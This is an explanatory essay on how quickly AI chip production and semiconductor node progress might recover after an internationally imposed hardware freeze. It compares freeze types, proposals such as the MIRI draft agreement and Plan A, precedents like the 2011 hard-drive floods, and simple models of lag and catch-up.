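# How quickly chip output and node progress would rebound after a hardware freeze

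## What a hardware freeze would stop and how a rebound is measured

A hardware freeze is a years-long halt or cap on making advanced computer chips, building capacity to make them, or developing better ones. The idea comes from the debate over slowing artificial intelligence. Companies train and run the largest AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. That gives governments something physical to stop, which they mostly lack when regulating software.

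A freeze might end as planned or because the agreement between governments collapsed. Either way, much of its value depends on how quickly the chip industry recovers. If chip output and technology soon returned to where they would have been without the freeze, it would have delayed AI hardware only while it lasted. If the industry had lost engineers, suppliers and skill, the delay would last longer than the freeze, perhaps by many years. No government has ever frozen the leading part of the chip industry, so estimates of the rebound have to rely on how the industry works and on partial precedents.

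### How firms make an AI chip

Chip production starts with a design. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei use software to lay out billions of transistors, and most of these companies own no chip factory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the computing power available from AI chips, with Google's and Amazon's providing much of the rest.

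The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines there lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the film, and repeat the cycle for each layer. An advanced wafer takes months to finish. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run.

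For the finest patterns the fab needs EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines.

A processor also needs fast memory right next to it. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a vertical stack of memory chips, and three companies (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all of it. In the last step, packaging, a specialised plant mounts the bare processor, called a die, and its memory stacks on a shared base with dense wiring. TSMC now makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but they all still go to Taiwan for packaging, as James (2026) reported in July in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Packaging and HBM, rather than the supply of logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

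Four industry terms recur in discussions of a restart. A *node* is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3 nm or 2 nm; the number is a label and isn't the size of anything on the chip. *Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It usually starts low on a new node and rises as engineers find and fix the causes of defects, which they can do only while the fab is processing wafers. A *ramp* is the period in which a fab or node grows from its first wafers to full volume. *Qualification* is the testing that a tool, material or process must pass before anyone can sell chips made with it, so even changing a chemical supplier can delay a fab.

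### Five kinds of freeze

"Stopping chip production" could mean very different things on the factory floor.

| Kind of freeze | What stops | What goes on | What remains at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cap | New fabs and new production lines | Existing fabs, up to full volume | Working fabs with practised staff, but builders and tool makers short of recent work |
| AI-chip stop | AI processors, and the HBM and packaging that serve them | The same logic fabs, making chips for phones and other products | Logic lines in good order, weaker memory and packaging lines |
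| Warm idle | All or nearly all wafers | The clean room, tool upkeep and a core staff | Tools that work, and teams with little recent production behind them |
| Cold shutdown | Production and the fab's own systems; most staff leave | Little beyond guarding the site | A building and tools in uncertain condition |
| Dismantling | Everything; owners scrap or sell the tools | Nothing on the site | Documents, patents and people's memories |

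A stop on AI chips alone would mainly damage HBM production and advanced packaging, the two steps that were already the bottleneck in 2025, because they depend far more on AI customers than logic fabs do. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the processes behind AI chips also produce smartphone chips, and that inspectors could easily tell the two apart because AI chips carry large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A logic fab could therefore switch customers and keep its yields up.

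Research adds a second dimension, because governments could freeze it or let it continue under any of the five. If fabs sat in warm idle while development teams kept working on pilot lines, the industry would come out of the freeze with a newer node developed, but without the yields that come only from volume production. Under a mild capacity cap with a strict ban on research, fabs would stay busy and maintain their yields, but the next node would be no closer than on the day the ban began. Even with dismantling, some research could continue in universities and institutes, although it is hard to see who would pay to develop a process that no factory could use.

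### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants AI development halted. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the text of an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades.

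Under Article VI of that draft, the fabs would keep running. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not yet monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Scher and colleagues want production to continue because they see large benefits in using existing AI and think monitoring can deal with the dangers.

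Two other provisions in the same article come closer to a freeze. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year to a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest expansion. The Council would also have to agree unanimously before anyone sold or transferred equipment for making AI chips, even within a member country. Either government could therefore block new production lines and, in practice, cap capacity on its own. Scher and colleagues justify the annual limit by arguing that spare capacity would allow a "rapid breakout", in which a country leaves the agreement and rushes to build superintelligence before others can stop it.

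The draft is stricter on research than on production. Article VIII restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", along with the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Node development might therefore continue or stop entirely, depending on that body's decision.

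Scher and colleagues suggest a harsher fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Governments could ban all new AI chips, and inspectors would check that each plant either makes only other chips or has closed down. That would mean an AI-chip stop at some plants and a cold shutdown or dismantling at others. Scher and colleagues also consider decommissioning the whole supply chain but do not adopt that option.

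The other prominent proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the chip controls. Its author wrote some of Plan A, but the post represents no one else's views. Both governments would tell chip designers and fabs to ship only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. They would use sales records to trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The post describes no limit on the number of chips, and computing power grows so fast in the scenario that a citizens'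 dividend pegged to it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The author thinks that some cheap measures could slow progress towards better chips, but that stopping it could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

Neither proposal starts by shutting down fabs. The MIRI draft includes a possible capacity cap and a possible research freeze. Plan A is barely a hardware freeze, since it governs where chips go and how their owners use them. Warm idle and cold shutdown would become realistic options mainly if a government wanted stricter measures than either proposal, or if a ban on AI chips left some plants without enough other work to stay open.

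### Output, node progress and lag

Chip output and node progress would both have to recover after a freeze, but they could recover at different times. Output is the number of chips, or the amount of computing power, that the industry makes in a year. Node progress is the arrival of successive nodes in volume production. If a freeze stopped research but let fabs expand, output could grow for years as companies built more copies of the same factory, while node progress stayed at zero.

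The yardstick for both is the counterfactual trend, the path that output or node progress would have followed without the freeze. *Lag* is how many years later than on that trend the industry reaches a given level. In symbols, if $Q(t)$ is output on the counterfactual trend in year $t$ and $R(t)$ is output on the real path, then the lag $L$ in year $t$ is the number that satisfies

$$R(t) = Q(t - L).$$

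If the trend would have brought chip output to a certain level in 2034 and output reaches that level in 2038, the lag is four years. For a node, the lag is the time between when it would have entered volume production and when it does.

If a cap holds output flat for five years, the lag is five years on the day the cap ends. Four paths are possible after that.

- Full catch-up: output grows faster than the old trend until the lag has shrunk to zero. After that, nobody could tell from the production figures that there had been a freeze.
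- Constant lag: the industry picks up where it stopped and grows at its old rate. It stays five years behind for good.
- Growing lag: output rises again, but more slowly than before the freeze, and the industry falls further behind each year.
- Overshoot: output passes the old trend, at least for a while, and the lag turns negative. This takes an overhang, meaning unused potential that built up during the freeze, such as finished chip designs that nobody had permission to manufacture.

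If a freeze takes output to zero, the lag is enormous on the first day, because output was last that low in the very distant past. The lag then falls quickly as the first ramps proceed, and readers can't infer much from it about which path the industry is on until after those ramps.

Annual output is also different from the stock of chips in use. Even after output had fully caught up, the stock would still lack the chips that nobody made during the freeze. A few years of normal output would make most of that gap small relative to the total stock, because production has grown so fast. According to the documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out.

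### The present trend

A freeze would interrupt rapid growth in AI chip output. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI reports some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, appears in the sales figures. If the trend continued at 2.5-fold a year, output that stayed five years behind it would be about a hundredth of the trend level.

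Chipmakers increasingly set that pace. Power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production is becoming the tightest one in 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Readers can compare its chip counts with these totals to work out how much of the growth comes from more chips and how much from better ones, though most of its estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two.

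How much of the growth in computing power comes from more chips rather than better ones depends heavily on the period. According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, Nvidia and Google together accounted for about 660,000 AI chips, or 394,000 H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2023. A year later they accounted for 1.62 million chips, or 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Units grew 2.5-fold and computing power 2.6-fold, so almost all of that year's growth came from more chips. But Nvidia brought out no new top generation in those twelve months, and its many sales of the much weaker H20 pulled down the average. In the third quarter of 2022, Nvidia was still selling mostly the older A100. Between then and the third quarter of 2024, its units grew about 2.2-fold a year and the computing power of its average chip about 1.5-fold a year.

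Other evidence suggests a similar contribution from better chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, which is the same 2.5-fold a year. According to a summary of the study in the newsletter Superintelligence, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year, so performance per chip also grew about 1.6-fold. Google's TPU processors show the effect of a change of generation within a single quarter. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more units in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice the computing power.

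A reasonable working estimate splits annual growth in computing capacity evenly, with about 1.6-fold from more chips and about 1.6-fold from better ones, though the gains from better chips come in jumps. If anything, this understates the contribution of better chips, because operations per second leave out some of what newer hardware does well. Jason Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

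Chips can improve without a new node. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, both use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and the B200 gets much of its extra performance from joining two large dies in one package. A ban only on new nodes would still allow such gains. A ban that also covered chip design, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft could, would remove nearly all of the second factor and cut growth in computing power from about 2.5-fold a year to about 1.6-fold, even if the industry kept adding chips as fast as it does now.

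## The case for a lasting delay

Some people expect a freeze to set the chip industry back by more years than the freeze lasts. They think a five-year freeze might leave the industry eight, ten or even twenty years behind where it would otherwise have been. Many of them want AI slowed down, so they count the extra delay as a benefit. They also tend to imagine a severe freeze, which could go as far as deliberately dismantling the supply chain.

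The case for a lasting delay rests on four premises: know-how sits in teams rather than documents, suppliers depend on steady orders, engineers improve yields only by producing chips, and each node builds on the last. If all four hold, an industry that stops will lose capabilities and have to regain them before it can make progress again.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern set out much of this case in *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012 and has revised the essay since. Gwern suggests that governments might be able to slow Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, by regulating fabs, because so few companies own advanced ones. The essay cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the older 130 nm node but only five at 22/20 nm. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and a 2017 estimate for TSMC's next one was $20 billion.

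### Why a stop might cost more than its own length

One advocate of dismantling the supply chain argued in April 2026 that no individual at TSMC knows how to make the most advanced chips, and that only the company working as a team can do it. An engineer who tunes an etching step knows how that step behaves and whom to ask when a fault shows up forty steps later. If those colleagues scatter, the written recipe survives but much of the troubleshooting knowledge is lost. The same advocate points out that Chinese industrial espionage has succeeded against other technology industries but not against TSMC. This is decent evidence that outsiders can't copy the team from its documents, but weaker evidence that the original engineers would lose their skill over five years away. Studies that measure forgetting are more direct evidence on that question.

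A fab also relies on many suppliers. Chipmaking can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). One missing input can halt production. During a freeze, the maker of such a chemical would have few or no orders, so it might close or switch its plant to another product. The fab would later have to find and qualify a substitute. Kumar (2025) thinks the whole chip sector could be in jeopardy if AI merely stopped growing.

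Gwern gives an example from 1993, when an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. Spot prices for memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, and the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. But the industry identified plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week, and Gwern quotes an analyst who blames other factors for the length of the shortage. The example therefore shows that losing one supplier can disrupt a whole market, but not that replacing a supplier takes years.

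Some suppliers would be much harder to replace than a resin maker. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only ASML makes EUV machines and that nobody matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield. The paper is about enforcing AI agreements, so it treats this concentration as useful because governments could halt production by stopping a handful of plants. The same concentration would also make the halt harder to undo. When one chipmaker fails in normal times, its rivals keep working and can hire its engineers, but after a worldwide stop every chipmaker would be out of practice.

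Yields would suffer because engineers need a steady flow of wafers to find the causes of defects. More generally, manufacturers tend to produce more cheaply and reliably as they accumulate output, a pattern called the experience curve. Gwern cites a database that documents it in about 60 areas of technology. He also describes how engineers building an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the 1940s found that premium vacuum tubes, sold as especially long-lived, often failed more than ordinary tubes from large production lines. The finished machine used the mass-market 6J6 for 1,979 of its 3,474 tubes.

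An experience curve alone doesn't imply a lasting delay. If a company kept all its experience through a five-year freeze, it would resume where it left off, five years behind where it would have been. The lag would exceed five years only if the company lost experience while idle, or lost the people and suppliers that let it use that experience.

Node progress might recover even more slowly. Engineers developing a 2 nm process start from tools, materials and staff already proven at 3 nm. If the 3 nm line has been idle for years, they have to restart it first or work without the data it would have produced. Gwern considers what would happen if only research or only production stopped. Without research, fabs could find some further savings in existing processes, but those would soon run out. Without fabs, research would be "sterile", because people could make chips only by hand in small numbers,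 and each advance would make a batch more expensive.

*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, but this refers to wholly new ways of making chips. An industry coming out of a freeze would be returning to processes it had already mastered.

These losses add up to a very long delay only if the industry has to repair them in sequence. Suppose that rebuilding a supplier, training a team and recovering yields each take two years. If all three can happen at once, the delay is two years. If each has to wait for the one before it, the delay is six. People who expect a lasting delay tend to assume that the repairs are sequential. That is reasonable for yields, because engineers can't learn from wafers that a fab can't yet make. It is less clear why training a team would have to wait for a chemical supplier to be rebuilt,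 or the reverse.

### Hard drives after the 2011 floods

Gwern's best evidence against a quick catch-up comes from a neighbouring industry, hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck a hub with about a quarter of the world's capacity for making them, and shipments took until September 2012 to recover.

Prices did much worse. Before the floods, by the essay's rule of thumb, the price of a given amount of storage halved every 12 months. In August 2012 a dollar bought about 20 gigabytes. Gwern projected that figure forward at the old rate, with no catch-up, and got about 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the real figure was 33. At the old pace of improvement, the lag had grown by roughly 15 months in two years, on top of the ground lost in the floods themselves.

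Backblaze, which buys hard drives in bulk to store backups, had a similar experience. The price it paid per gigabyte didn't return to its September 2011 level until September 2013, although industry pundits had predicted a recovery in three months to a year.

The floods probably don't explain all of this. Mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers, which weakened competition, and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. Prices were still falling unusually slowly in 2017, long after the factories had reopened. That looks more like the result of a maturing technology or weaker competition than of lost know-how. Still, the example shows that shipments can recover within a year without a return to the old rate of improvement.

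### What would refute each premise

All four premises are empirical, though the one about yields is true partly by definition, because yield is measured on finished wafers. The claim that a stop causes a delay longer than the stop itself is an inference from these premises.

| Claim | Status | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how sits in teams | Empirical | A mostly new team, with intact tools and good documents, reaches the old yields about as fast as the original team would |
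| Suppliers depend on steady orders | Empirical | Specialised suppliers go for years with hardly any chip orders, then deliver at their old quality within months |
| Yields come only from producing | Partly a matter of definition, otherwise empirical | A fab restarts after years of silence at close to its old yield, or a new node starts high after work on models and a few test wafers |
| Each node builds on the last | Empirical | A company skips volume production of one node and still launches the next on its original date |
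| A stop costs more than its own length | Inference | A whole industry stops for years, and its lag afterwards is no longer than the stop |

One firm's quick restart would be weak evidence that the whole industry could recover quickly, because the slowest essential firm would hold back the rest. A memory maker might restart easily while ASML's lens suppliers could not.

### The proposal to dismantle the supply chain

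In July 2026, a commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the argument under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. The commenter asked why governments willing to sign such a deal wouldn't go further and destroy many of the existing AI chips, the fabs, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment for making those machines. Governments could also disperse the teams at all the companies involved, the commenter added, "so institutional knowledge is lost".

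The commenter wanted a slow rebound because agreements break down. The scenario includes a stricter alternative called Plan S, which would stop AI development but let fabs keep growing slowly under regulation. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the Plan A team has some sympathy for Plan S but doesn't recommend it, partly because the team expects such an agreement to be unstable. If it failed, countries would go back to racing. The commenter argued that a collapse would look much less worrying if the supply chain were gone, since even countries working at full speed would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train leading AI systems again. During those years they could negotiate a new pause.

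Intact factories also add to the breakout risk that worries Scher and colleagues, because the factories could keep producing chips for many years after a country withdrew.

Someone who was apparently one of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but raised the problem of secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 AI chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have plenty of computing power, but it might gain a lot in a world without a chip supply chain. The writer described such a project in 2040, with algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient than in 2030, only a few years from automating AI research. The writer didn't think it was obvious which plan was better.

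The original commenter was less worried about this. The commenter believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use and that a hidden project would have nowhere to buy more. The commenter also put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* gives some support to the point about buying new chips, stating that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because such a plant is too large and complex.

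The reply was about who might gain power while the industry was gone, and it didn't dispute the estimate of 10 to 20 years. Hidden chips would do little to speed the return of fabs. Engineers who secretly kept a small production line running would speed it much more, because they would preserve the practice that dismantling was meant to destroy.

### Where the estimates come from

The commenter gave no calculation for the 10 to 20 years. The figure covers training new AI systems as well as rebuilding the factories, so the hardware part should be somewhat shorter. The estimate still implies a very long lag. If governments dismantled the industry in 2030 and let it restart in 2040, by this estimate it would regain its 2030 level between 2050 and 2060, 20 to 30 years behind the trend.

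Forgetting alone would struggle to produce a delay that long. Suppose that output grows in step with accumulated experience, multiplying by a factor $g$ each year, and that a fraction $s$ of the experience survives the freeze. The extra delay $E$, in years on top of the freeze itself, is then

$$E = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g}.$$

The number of AI chips has been growing roughly 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, losing half its experience would set the industry back about a year and a half, and losing nine-tenths would set it back about five years. A ten-year setback would require losing around 99 percent. The model is crude, and growth after a restart could be slower, which would make each of these delays longer. But it suggests that an estimate of 10 to 20 years depends mainly on the destruction of tools and of the companies that make them, which a milder freeze would leave intact.

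A commenter in the same discussion, who seems to have worked on Plan A, described a variant called "Plan A*". Governments would let research on algorithms continue but heavily restrict the supply of computing power, which would slow the research too. The commenter thought that in many possible worlds this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. That figure is the time gained while the restrictions are in force, not an estimate of how fast chip production would recover afterwards. The commenter explained why the restrictions would cause a delay but not how they arrived at its length.

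According to an older estimate, from 2022, losing Taiwan's chip industry to war or embargo would reduce world chip production to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, even after investors started to spend the trillions of dollars needed to replace it. The reasoning is similar to the chain of premises above. New fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years to build, and might then have poor yields without TSMC's engineers and the ASML staff who work beside them. Samsung's and Intel's fabs would also lack Taiwanese materials. An industry specialist in the same discussion estimated the setback at a decade or more.

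Nobody in that discussion calculated the 15-year estimate by adding up these steps, so it is best read as an informed guess. The event also differs from most freezes because war could cut off the engineers as well as the factories, whereas a government that idled a fab could pay its core staff to stay. The estimate is also slightly out of date, since TSMC now makes some of its advanced dies in Arizona.

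## The case for a fast catch-up, and for a lag equal to the freeze

People who expect a fast recovery argue that the fabs and their tools would still exist unless governments dismantled the industry. Engineers would be returning to processes they had already made work, and repeating a known result usually costs less than finding it. Chipmakers plan nodes years ahead, so they would know what to try next. If governments allowed research and chip design to continue, some of that work might already be finished on paper. Whoever made the first new chips could also charge a great deal for them.

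Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. AI companies also kept saying they wanted to expand faster than their suppliers could manage. Several years without new chips would probably increase demand further.

Some evidence from AI software suggests that following a known path is quicker. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead over China in AI at about four to eight months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. On those estimates, Chinese companies make the same progress 1.5 to 3 times as fast when they have a leader to copy. However, software is much easier to copy than a chip process, and nobody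 would be ahead after a worldwide freeze.

Most of these advantages would help the industry return to its pre-freeze level, which is easier than catching up with the trend. After a five-year freeze, being on trend at today's growth rates would mean making roughly ten times as many chips a year, each roughly ten times as powerful. Nobody would have made those chips before, and most of the fabs for them wouldn't exist. Even if every old fab restarted overnight at full yield, the industry would still be five years behind the trend.

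To close that gap, output has to grow faster than it did before the freeze. If the trend multiplies output by $g$ a year and the recovering industry multiplies it by $h$, the time $T$ needed to eliminate a lag of $L$ years is

$$T = \frac{L\,\ln g}{\ln(h/g)}.$$

An industry five years behind a trend of 2.5-fold growth a year would need a little over five years to catch up if it grew sixfold a year, as AI chip sales did in 2023. At threefold a year, it would need 25 years. A fast catch-up therefore requires the industry to grow much faster than it did before the freeze, and the usual explanation for how it could is that potential builds up while people wait.

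### The overhang argument

This idea comes from a debate about pausing AI itself. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism brought together forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* and explained an objection to pausing, known as compute overhang.

AI improves partly through better algorithms and partly through faster, cheaper hardware. A ban on training large models might slow progress on algorithms slightly, but "it wouldn't slow hardware progress at all". When the ban ended, companies would rush to train models on the hardware developed in the meantime, and AI would advance in one jump. Critics of a pause thought this more dangerous than gradual progress, which lets developers find faults while their systems are still fairly simple.

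One of those critics calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. The critic also observed that most pause proposals at the time did not restrict hardware research, because a ban would be hard to pass when so many other industries use the same chips.

The 2026 version of the argument is more about unused chips than better ones. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement can produce "dry tinder", such as large amounts of computing power that nobody is using to develop AI. If the agreement then dissolved, companies could turn all of it to AI development at once, and AI abilities might rise very fast. Because of this risk, Plan A includes a deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction.

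Both versions depend on chips improving or piling up while companies can't train with them. A hardware freeze would stop the improvement. If it also stopped output, the stock of chips would shrink as old ones wore out. A commenter on Plan A argued for banning new lithography machines and shutting down the existing ones, because a breakdown of the agreement would be less dangerous if the world had fewer fast chips each year.

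A hardware freeze could still create an overhang in algorithms. If researchers spent the freeze learning to do more with old chips, AI capabilities might jump when new chips arrived. That jump would speed the fabs' recovery only indirectly, for example by making buyers willing to pay more for each chip.

### What could build up during a hardware freeze

In 2024, a LessWrong commenter extended the overhang idea to factories while discussing plans by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to raise money for a huge expansion of chipmaking. The commenter argued that an "advanced fab" overhang would be as dangerous as a compute overhang, so it was safer to push every technology forward. The worry about a freeze would be that people might learn how to build much better fabs without building them, then build them all at once.

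Another participant replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth hibernates for 20 years and wakes in 2044. They would carry on from where they had stopped, and AI would then develop just as fast as it would have without the sleep. A delay builds up potential only if something keeps advancing while something else holds it back. The first commenter soon partly conceded, writing, "Maybe I got carried away with the whole 'everything overhang' idea".

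Idle fabs mostly fail this test. They could produce more than they do during a freeze, but their capacity doesn't grow while they are idle, so restarting them only restores the old level of output. A freeze on AI chips alone could be different if demand for phone and car chips kept logic fabs expanding, because their owners could later switch the extra capacity to AI processors. HBM and packaging plants, however, would have had no such customers to keep them growing.

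Finished designs are a better candidate. A company could design several generations of chips during a freeze, then skip straight to the latest when it ended. Suppose, very generously, that this recovered all of the tenfold improvement per chip that the industry had missed in five years. With the number of chips still at its old level, output would be about a tenth of the trend, and the lag would be about two and a half years instead of five. The real gain would be smaller, because many improvements need a new node or faster memory, and engineers couldn't test their designs on real silicon. A design might also go out of date before anyone made it, since the design of an AI accelerator limits which neural networks it can run well, as a LessWrong commenter who works on these chips pointed out. Under the MIRI draft, governments could also restrict the design work itself.

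The same goes for tools that companies have designed but not built. If governments let ASML and its suppliers keep making prototypes, the next generation of machines might be ready for production when the freeze ended, though the companies would still have to manufacture them in quantity. If the freeze covered toolmakers too, they would have only drawings and perhaps a few experimental parts.

A technology company that couldn't buy chips for five years wouldn't necessarily save the money until the freeze ended. It might pay its shareholders or invest in something else. Investors could probably raise large sums again if new chips looked profitable enough, but at first they would compete for the same few suppliers, and new fabs take years to build.

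### A model in which a lab catches up

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a precise account of how a pause can cost less than its own length. The paper is a mathematical model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research to make its AI more capable. Capability, written $F$, runs from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It rises at the rate

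$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $K$ is the company's computing power and $x$ is the share it uses for capability research. The function $\phi(F)$ represents how much better AI speeds up the research. Gan sets $\varepsilon$ to one half, so quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research. In the main scenario, computing power doubles every six months and getting from 0 to 1 takes 18 months.

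Now suppose that the company pauses capability research for 12 months at the very start. Its computing power keeps growing and is four times as large when research resumes, so research restarts at twice the speed it had at the original start. The advantage narrows as the company catches up. By the last level of capability, research is about 1.35 times as fast as it was at that level on the original schedule. The remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18, and the company finishes only 5.2 months late. The general formula for the delay at the end is

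$$D = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left[1 + \left(e^{\gamma\delta}-1\right)e^{-\gamma T_0}\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the length of the pause, $T_0$ is the original 18 months, and $\gamma$ is $\varepsilon$ times the growth rate of computing power, or about 0.058 a month. The company is 12 months behind when it restarts, and the lag shrinks from there. If the original schedule had been 36 months long, the lag at the end would be only about two months.

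All of this catch-up comes from the growth of $K$ during the pause. Gan also uses a case in which computing power doesn't grow until research resumes. The company then restarts with what it had when it stopped, so it follows its old path and reaches every milestone 12 months late. The same equation covers cases between and beyond these two, assuming computing power returns to its old growth rate after the pause.

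| Computing power during a 12-month pause | Research speed at restart, compared with the original start | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold, as before | 2 times | 5.2 months |
| Grows twofold | 1.4 times | 8.4 months |
| Stands still | Unchanged | 12 months |
| Falls by a fifth | 0.9 times | 13.3 months |

A freeze that stopped all new AI chips would push an AI company towards the bottom two rows. The company could still buy chips from other companies or use its own more efficiently, but the world's total number of chips would stop growing.

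Gan takes the main timings from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the exact months are illustrative. Gan also uses a short doubling time for computing power. If it doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates for chips sold worldwide, the delay in the first row would be 6.7 months. Gan acknowledges as a limitation the assumption that computing power grows regardless of the rules, which a hardware freeze would break.

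The model describes an AI company, so it can't predict how quickly a fab would recover, but similar reasoning applies to chipmaking. The industry could catch up if something it needs kept growing during the freeze and made engineers faster afterwards. Process research might do that, and so might AI tools that helped engineers find defects or design equipment. Under a strict freeze, the number of working fabs and of engineers with recent production experience would at best stay constant, as in the third row.

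### Could governments force a faster recovery?

Some people who doubt a long setback expect governments to step in. In one LessWrong exchange, a writer claimed that a war that destroyed most of TSMC would easily set chip manufacturing back ten years or more because the supply chain is so complex. A second writer called this "misinformed", saying that TSMC has several fabs outside Taiwan and that governments would work harder to restore supply than they did after the Covid pandemic. The second writer added that governments might even use the military or the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry in an emergency. The first writer answered that the most advanced fabs were in Taiwan and asked how long it would take to build equivalent ones in the United States from scratch.

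President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put domestic chipmaking at the centre of its strategy, and Trump reportedly used tariff threats to get investment pledges from companies such as TSMC, according to Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance*. Yet federal officials had already been trying for years to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. ABS News Service's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026) reported in February that they had given technology executives secret briefings about the danger of a Chinese blockade, and that President Biden had offered grants worth billions of dollars, but that Taiwan still dominated high-end chipmaking.

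This record isn't a fair test of how fast chipmaking could move in an emergency. Chip buyers could still get what they wanted from Taiwan, so they had little reason to pay for a slow and expensive move. They wouldn't have that alternative after a freeze. Still, the record suggests that shifting advanced chipmaking takes years, even with government money and pressure.

A freeze would also differ from a war. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would probably still be standing, which would make recovery easier, but its foreign fabs would have been idle too, so they couldn't have maintained the skills needed to restart the others. Government support would depend on how the freeze ended. Governments that had agreed to lift it gradually might deliberately hold the industry back, but if the freeze collapsed, they would race to restore supply.

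### Resuming at the old pace

The constant-lag view falls between these two: the industry would resume at its old pace, as if its factories had hibernated, and stay about one freeze-length behind where it would have been. This corresponds to the case in Gan's model where computing power stays constant.

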